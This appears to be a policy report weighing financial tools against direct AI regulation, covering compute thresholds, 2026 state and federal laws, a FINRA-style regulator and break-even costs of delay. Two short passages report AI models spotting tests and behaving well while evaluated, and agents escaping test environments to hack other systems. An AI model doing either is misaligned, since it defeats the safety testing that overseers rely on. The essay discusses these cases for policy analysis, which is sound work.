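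| Liability | Dangerous releases | Fairly | Deters some useful products | Now, under general law | Have too little money to pay |
| Policy rate | Capability growth | Barely | Unemployment, fewer new homes | Next meeting, with effects over 1–3 years | Pay with cash or new shares |
| Bank capital rule | Capability growth | Barely | Less credit for other borrowers | Months or more | Borrow from funds or bond investors |
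| Financial disclosure | Whatever incidents it counts | Indirectly | May make raising money easier | Now for facts that matter to investors | Stay private, or publish vague warnings |

Interest rates and bank rules affect only the growth of AI capabilities, and a developer short of money might handle releases and security less well. Most of the direct tools, including testing, audits and liability, address releases and security but do little to slow the development of new capabilities.

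Where AI safety policy has a gap, direct rules could fill it better than financial tools. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before using each new frontier model for research would cause several times as much delay as a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, even using their high estimate for the rate rise. The wait also wouldn't raise borrowing costs for homebuyers.

### How direct rules can fail

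A compute threshold can miss a capable model that took little compute to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Models like o1 also do better with more time to work on a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that improvement.

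Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the synthetic data it learns from. The model exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Developers have an incentive to choose whichever answers keep their models below the threshold, and states might answer differently.

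Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research. Such a rule would cover everything a developer does, including its small models and its security. A revenue threshold is easier to check than a spending threshold, but it could miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Reliable figures on research spending would require standard definitions and auditors, so financial disclosure could help a direct rule work.

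Tests can also miss dangerous models. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70 percent of those and never fails a safe model. A model that passes still has a 3.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect it and behave well while being tested, the chance rises to 6.7 percent. This is realistic, since Anthropic's most capable released model also showed the most awareness of being tested.

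The timing of tests also matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A test before release would come too late if the developer had already used the model for its own research.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states, including California and New York, have laws about frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.002% of annual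 revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the annual independent audits it requires of large frontier developers don't begin until 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. None of these duties stops a developer from releasing a model that has failed a safety test.

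California's law also defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold still has duties as a company, but the duties that apply to each frontier model might not cover some of the developer's most capable models.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the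 AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply at the stage where some of the clearest incidents have happened.

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

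- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is closest to the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues favor.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

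The SAFE AI Act therefore comes closest to covering all the targets, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they wouldn't start until July 2028.

### Borrowing methods from finance

A government can also apply the methods of financial regulation to AI, which is different from using financial policy on AI companies. Rules made this way act on models and developers, so they are dedicated AI rules and, in Tinbergen's terms, new tools.

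The best-known proposal would copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body, supervised by the SEC, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who must join and fund it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry.

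Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed design. Developers would have to pass safety tests before deploying a model, even internally, which would close one of the gaps in testing before release. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the body's board by two or three. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the body failed to act. A charge on compute providers, within limits set by law, would fund the body. Thomas intends the charge only as funding, but it would work like a small version of the compute levy described earlier.

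Supporters of a FINRA-style body for AI mainly value the money and expertise it would have. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which Congress doesn't let agencies pay. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that fees from members would also free the body from annual budget decisions in Congress.

Critics worry that the industry would regulate itself. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Truth on the Market raises a similar concern about licensed private verifiers, because the companies they assess would pay them, just as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies. Thomas's independent board and compute charge would reduce this problem, although the body would still rely on industry staff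 to help draft its rules.

The constitutional objection may be harder to answer. Cato Institute (2026) notes that a private body able to expel a developer or block a model could decide whether a company can sell its product. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate only when public officials keep the final say. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Thomas's design gives the supervisor a veto and lets developers appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. But some courts have suggested that the supervisor must also be able to edit the private body's rules, which would make the body less independent of politics.

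The reported White House plan would put the new body under the SEC. Fortune (2026) calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. That seems too strong, because Thomas also describes supervised self-regulators for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The SEC has the most experience with such bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. A body under the SEC would still regulate AI directly, since it would test models rather than change what developers pay to borrow.

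Regulators could also make AI developers hold capital against the harm their models might cause, as banks do against bad loans. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of revenue must keep 20 percent of it in safe bonds if its models are hard to verify, but only 5 percent if outside tests find them reliable. Its shareholders want a return of 12 percent and the bonds pay 4 percent, so each dollar in reserve costs 8 cents a year. Moving to the lower requirement would free $15 billion and save $1.2 billion a year, which the developer could spend on safety.

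The reserve would also help pay victims, but $20 billion is tiny compared with a catastrophe that costs trillions. Its main value would be the incentive to reduce risk, which depends on the regulator measuring risk well. A developer would respond to the regulator's risk rating even if it thought the rating was too high, which is an advantage over liability. But the rule would affect a developer with as much cash as Anthropic only if the reserve had to be separate from money it planned to spend on compute.

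AI safeguards could also tighten automatically, as capital requirements do under the Basel rules. A bank that takes on more risk-weighted assets needs more capital, without a new decision by its supervisor. An AI rule could require more hours of adversarial testing and stronger protection of model weights each time a developer's models reached a higher capability score. Developers would know the requirements in advance, and the regulator wouldn't have to argue for stricter ones while developers were racing each other. The regulator could also tighten the rules for everyone if several developers relied on the same weak safeguard, a problem that reviews of one model at a time might miss.

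Before the 2008 crisis, the Basel rules began to let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, which gave the banks an incentive to produce low ones. Regulators later limited how far those calculations could reduce a bank's required capital. An AI developer that calculated its own capability score would have the same incentive to keep it low, so someone else would have to run the tests.

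## Deciding whether to use a financial tool while AI law lags

No American AI law yet lets the government block dangerous training runs or releases, and the most ambitious pending bill mostly wouldn't take effect before mid-2028. A policymaker who expects dangerous models before then has to decide what to do in the meantime, and the financial tools already exist.

### The case for acting now

Economists have a theory for this situation. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster asked what a government should do when it can't restore one of the many conditions for an ideal economy, such as every price equaling the cost of making one more unit. They proved that it is generally wrong to satisfy all the other conditions, because the missing one changes the best setting for everything connected with it.

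Take a city that can't charge drivers for the congestion they cause. Carrying one more train passenger costs $5, so in an ideal city the fare would be $5. But each car trip delays other drivers by an amount worth $4. If one in four of the passengers whom a cheaper fare attracts would otherwise have driven, the best fare is:

$5 − 0.25 × $4 = $4

The best fare is still $5 if cheaper fares attract only people who would have stayed at home, but it is higher if cheaper fares encourage people to move to distant suburbs and drive more.

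In AI policy, the dedicated AI rule is the equivalent of the missing toll. If a good rule is in force, a central bank should set its rate for inflation and employment alone. Without one, the best rate may be different, so an economist can't dismiss using the rate for AI safety merely because it mixes two goals. But it doesn't follow that the rate should be higher. That depends on how much dangerous development a higher rate prevents, just as the best train fare depends on how many passengers give up driving. If a rate rise mainly freed workers and steel for data centers and reduced safety research, the best rate for AI safety could even be lower than the rate needed to control inflation.

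Lipsey and Lancaster also showed that when several conditions fail, fixing one doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. Slowing American developers while nothing slows Chinese ones could be such a partial fix.

Supporters have a better argument, which is that gaining time is valuable. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delay is worth more when a mistake would be permanent. For example, a government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it can't undo the loss of the valley once it is flooded.

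Suppose a new AI system would bring the world $1 trillion if it is safe and cost it $20 trillion if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 4 percent. Releasing it at once is worth $160 billion on average. Waiting a year costs $50 billion. If researchers learn for certain during that year whether the system is safe, waiting is worth $910 billion on average. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth only $110 billion, so releasing it at once would be better.

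Delay is valuable if somebody uses it to learn something or build a defense. A rate rise that slowed training by a week but also took compute from a developer's safety team might waste the time gained. Supporters can add that a central bank can reverse a rate rise within weeks, while nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. That is an advantage, although some people who lose their jobs because of a rate rise won't get them back.

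The practical argument is that agencies don't need to wait for Congress. During the Biden administration, Phillips and Conner reviewed 11 existing legal authorities in *Financial Regulatory Agencies* and concluded that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use them, even if AI also needs new laws. They were writing about risks to finance, so their argument applies to capability risk only by analogy. They warn that each proposal needs further vetting before an agency acts on it.

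The same reasoning applies to powers outside finance, some of which act much more directly on AI models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that the government could use on frontier AI before Congress passed a new one. They put the Defense Production Act, export control regulations and emergency economic powers among the most promising, and two years later the government used export controls.

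### What improvised action achieved in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models in a letter to the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

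The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The two sides disagree about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could do it.

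Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. One drawback is that the filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. The episode also harmed customers, who lost two models they had started to rely on, and investors. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares while the government might switch off its models again at any time.

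The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model." The first preview, on 26 June, went to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), denied that the government had given permission, saying developers didn't need any.

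The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has moved more slowly. It opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, so it could punish a developer for misleading customers about safety, but it would have a harder case against one that told the truth about a dangerous model.

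| Action | How fast | What it achieved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic | Hours | A stronger filter, and promises of earlier government testing | 18 days without Fable 5 for the public |
| Request to OpenAI | In time for the launch | 13 days of limited release and more testing | Most customers waited |
| FTC inquiry | Months | Demands for documents and testimony, but no finding by late October | Legal work, and possibly changes to models |

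None of these actions used a financial tool. A rate rise on 12 June would have taken a year or more to affect AI spending and would have done nothing about a model already on sale. By contrast, the letter took effect the same evening, which weakens one of the main arguments for using central banks, that they act quickly.

The three actions dealt with releases and how companies treat their customers, and they probably did little to slow capability growth. The export controls may have slowed some research by shutting foreign employees out of Anthropic's best models, but Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees may have been the people who could fix the safeguards. If a financial tool has a role that existing powers can't fill better, it is in slowing capability growth.

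Most of the criticism was about how the government had acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* objects that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Thomas concluded by the end of July that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working.

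### Objections and replies

Most of the people a rate rise would hurt have nothing to do with AI. Supporters can reply that an AI catastrophe would hurt the same people far more, and that the government could compensate them with tax cuts. The first reply holds only if the rise makes a catastrophe less likely. The second is more promising than it sounds, because tight money with a looser budget, the mix that Tobin described, would protect many jobs, though it would not protect homebuilding. A higher risk weight on data center loans would spare most bystanders, although small businesses might lose some credit.

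A central bank that used its interest rate for AI safety could also lose some of its power over inflation, because that power depends partly on people believing the bank will act. If it raised the rate by half a percentage point, with a quarter point of that for AI safety, investors would have to guess how worried it was about prices. When a dedicated AI rule came into force and the bank removed the quarter point, some investors would think it had become less committed to controlling inflation. Announcing the two parts separately would reduce the confusion, but campaigners on climate or housing would soon ask for rate changes for their causes too. The loss of trust seems the most serious objection to using interest rates, because a central bank can take years to win it back. A bank supervisor has a milder version of the problem, since investors use capital ratios to judge how safe a bank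 is. A risk weight that reflected the danger of AI models, instead of the chance that a borrower defaults, would make those ratios less informative.

A stopgap could also make legislators feel that somebody is already dealing with the problem. So far in 2026, improvised action seems to have had the opposite effect. Anthropic responded to the export controls by asking for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called on Congress to hold hearings immediately. But the June order probably produced such demands because it was sudden and looked arbitrary to many people. A slightly higher interest rate would attract much less attention from people who care about AI, and it could stay in place for years without a hearing. A fixed end date would be a better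 safeguard than hoping for an outcry.

Rich and foreign developers would also gain an advantage. The evidence from June on foreign developers is rather discouraging even for direct action, since a user who lost Fable 5 could have done the disputed task with Kimi. American pressure has little effect on Chinese companies. The White House's voluntary testing framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a person familiar with the framework told Axios, "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

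The reply is that a small delay can't give away much of a lead. If the leading American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, losing three weeks still leaves them more than five months ahead. This reply works only because the tool is weak. A rate rise large enough to delay them by six months would erase the lead. The advantage that higher rates give rich developers is harder to answer, because even a small rate rise creates it. A government could partly offset it with a levy on compute, but then it would have a dedicated AI rule and less need for the financial tool.

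The last objection is that voters never agreed to this use of financial policy. Legislators gave central banks and supervisors independence to pursue a few agreed goals without interference, and AI safety wasn't one of them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the administration's AI policy as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Adam Conner, who had co-written the advice that agencies shouldn't wait, was much more worried by August 2026. Conner warned in a piece for the Center for American Progress that a president could secretly let one political party use a new model before an election but not the other. The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

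Conner's two positions are compatible. An agency that publishes a proposal, takes comments and defends the result in court is using an existing power in a way that voters can follow and overturn. A secret framework allows none of this. Supporters of a financial tool can answer part of the objection by acting in public, and they could answer nearly all of it by asking the legislature for a short vote of approval. But a legislature that could agree on that might also be able to agree on a simple AI rule.

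### Would a crash in AI shares help?

Financial policy could also slow AI by accident if it set off a crash. People who worry about AI risk disagree in online forums about whether that would be good.

Those who see a crash as an opportunity argue that it would distract AI executives, turn the press against them and weaken their lobbying. For a short time, a coalition of artists, workers, environmentalists and safety advocates might then get limits on compute and stricter liability. But some of them admit that rules against the most extreme risks would become harder to pass, because the public would stop believing in very powerful AI.

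Others expect a crash to damage AI safety. Many of the field's donors hold shares in AI companies, so safety organizations would lose funding when developers do. People who had warned about the technology might look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and legislators might lose interest for several years.

They also disagree about how much a crash would slow the technology. Some expect a modest delay as startups fail and data center plans shrink. A skeptic could reply that governments might pay for the largest projects. By the earlier conversion, a crash that halved AI investment for a year would leave total compute about 32 percent lower at the end of the year than otherwise, delaying dangerous capabilities by between 17 days and eight months. The low figure may be closer, because a crash doesn't destroy chips. Bankrupt data center owners would sell theirs cheaply, and a developer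 with plenty of cash could end up with more compute than it had planned to buy. Share prices alone are a poor guide to progress. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about half its market value during 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The political argument for a crash seems weaker than the economic one. After the 2008 crisis, Congress took almost two years to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which dealt mainly with banks and derivatives because those had caused the damage. After an AI crash, Congress would more likely write rules on data center debt than on models that can help make a pathogen. A regulator has no good reason to cause a crash, though safety advocates would be wise to have a bill ready in case of one.

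### What a month of delay would have to be worth

A break-even calculation shows how valuable a delay would have to be to justify a rate rise. The main cost of the rise is lost output. Svensson estimated that in Sweden, a rise lasting one year would increase unemployment by about half a point at its peak. Suppose that unemployment averages a quarter point higher over two years, and that each extra point of unemployment goes with 2 percent less output. Output is then half a percent lower for two years. For the American economy, which produces roughly $32 trillion a year, the loss is about $320 billion.

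The break-even value of a month's delay is this cost divided by the length of the delay in months:

value of a month = $320 billion / months of delay

The last column of the table converts this value into a probability. It shows how much a month's delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of world output.

| Delay from a one-point rise | What a month must be worth | Required fall in the chance of catastrophe per month of delay |
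|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (low estimate) | $58 trillion | 5.8 percentage points |
| 2 days | $4.8 trillion | 0.48 points |
| 1 week | $1.4 trillion | 0.14 points |
| 3 weeks (high estimate) | $460 billion | 0.05 points |

Estimates of how long a rate rise would delay dangerous capabilities range from a few hours to three weeks, a factor of more than 100. If a policymaker believes that an extra year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, or 0.25 points a month, then a month's delay is worth $2.5 trillion and the rate rise breaks even at about four days. If an extra year would lower the chance by 12 points, it breaks even at about one day. Both figures are within the estimated range, so a rate rise could be justified for someone who thinks the danger is high. But the true delay is probably closer to a few hours than to three weeks, and at four hours neither policymaker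 should raise the rate.

The $320 billion estimate could be too high, because some of the lost output would help lower inflation, which is a benefit if inflation is above target. If that benefit offset half the cost, every break-even value would fall by half. But the delay estimates assume that the rise lasts, so a one-year rise would probably achieve less than the table shows.

A more serious problem is that the rise might increase the risk. For the policymaker who values a month's delay at $2.5 trillion, a one-week delay is worth about $580 billion, $260 billion more than it costs. If the rise also made developers cut safety work, and this raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, the harm would be $500 billion, more than the policy's net benefit. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened.

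People who consider human extinction much worse than the loss of $1,000 trillion will find even a four-hour delay worth paying for. But they would also find almost any policy with a slight benefit worthwhile, so they need to compare tools with each other. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, $320 billion would pay for 320,000 engineers for a year. Far fewer people than that could do the work, so the government could hire all of them and still have most of the money left.

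The higher risk weight on data center loans does much better on this measure. Suppose, probably too pessimistically, that every dollar of AI investment it prevents costs society a dollar. In the high case, the rule costs $21 billion and produces a 13-day delay, so a month of delay must be worth only about $50 billion for the rule to break even. In the low case, it costs $120 million and produces a delay of about nine minutes, so a month must be worth about $560 billion. The policymaker who values a month at $2.5 trillion should accept the rule in both cases. But a nine-minute delay hardly justifies a supervisor's time, and both estimates again depend on the rule affecting every leading developer equally.

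### A procedure for deciding

A policymaker who still wants to use a financial tool could follow these steps in order and stop at the first one the tool fails. None of the steps requires certainty about AI.

1. **Check the legal authority.** An agency can use a power only for the purposes its statute allows, and a court may strike down anything else. The June order shows how uncertain this can be, since Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that export control law fits.

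2. **Look for an existing power that acts closer to the models.** For stopping a dangerous release, the events of June 2026 show that the American government already has one. For improving tests and security, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with an exemption from antitrust law. The group could write testing guidelines at once, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them. A financial tool should go further only if its purpose is to slow capability growth and nothing more direct can do that.

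3. **State the target as a number with a date.** "Slow down AI" would let an official claim success whatever happened. A bank supervisor might instead aim to have the five largest American developers use 2 percent less compute for capability research by the end of 2027 than an independent forecast made in advance.

4. **Estimate the effect and choose the dose.** The average effect has to be above zero after allowing for lost safety research and for developers who aren't affected. If it is, Brainard's result argues for a small dose, and the policymaker can run the break-even calculation with local figures. For a rate rise, the policymaker should also include the loss of trust in the inflation target, which the calculation above leaves out.

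5. **Publish the plan and ask for consent.** The agency should explain how much of its decision is for AI safety and take comments before it acts. If the goal isn't in its statute, it needs a vote of the legislature.

6. **Choose what to watch before starting.** The best measure would be audited accounts of how developers use their compute. Until those exist, a supervisor can follow the interest rates that data center builders pay and the share of their loans that comes from investment funds. These figures arrive within months, while the effects on capability may take years to show.

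7. **Write down the signs of failure.** A supervisor might agree to withdraw the rule if other lenders replace more than 90 percent of the lost credit, if loans to small businesses fall by more than loans to data centers, or if any large developer reduces the share of compute it gives to safety. For a central bank, a clear fall in the inflation that people expect several years ahead should be enough. Without limits like these, an agency that sees no effect may conclude that it needs a larger dose.

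8. **Set an end date.** The tool should expire on the day a dedicated AI rule takes effect. If it expired when the rule passed, a law like the SAFE AI Act would leave a gap of 18 months. But a legislature may never pass the rule, so the tool also needs a fixed limit, such as one year, after which only the legislature can renew it. A central bank should announce in advance how it will remove its increase, so that investors don't mistake the cut for a change of mind about inflation.
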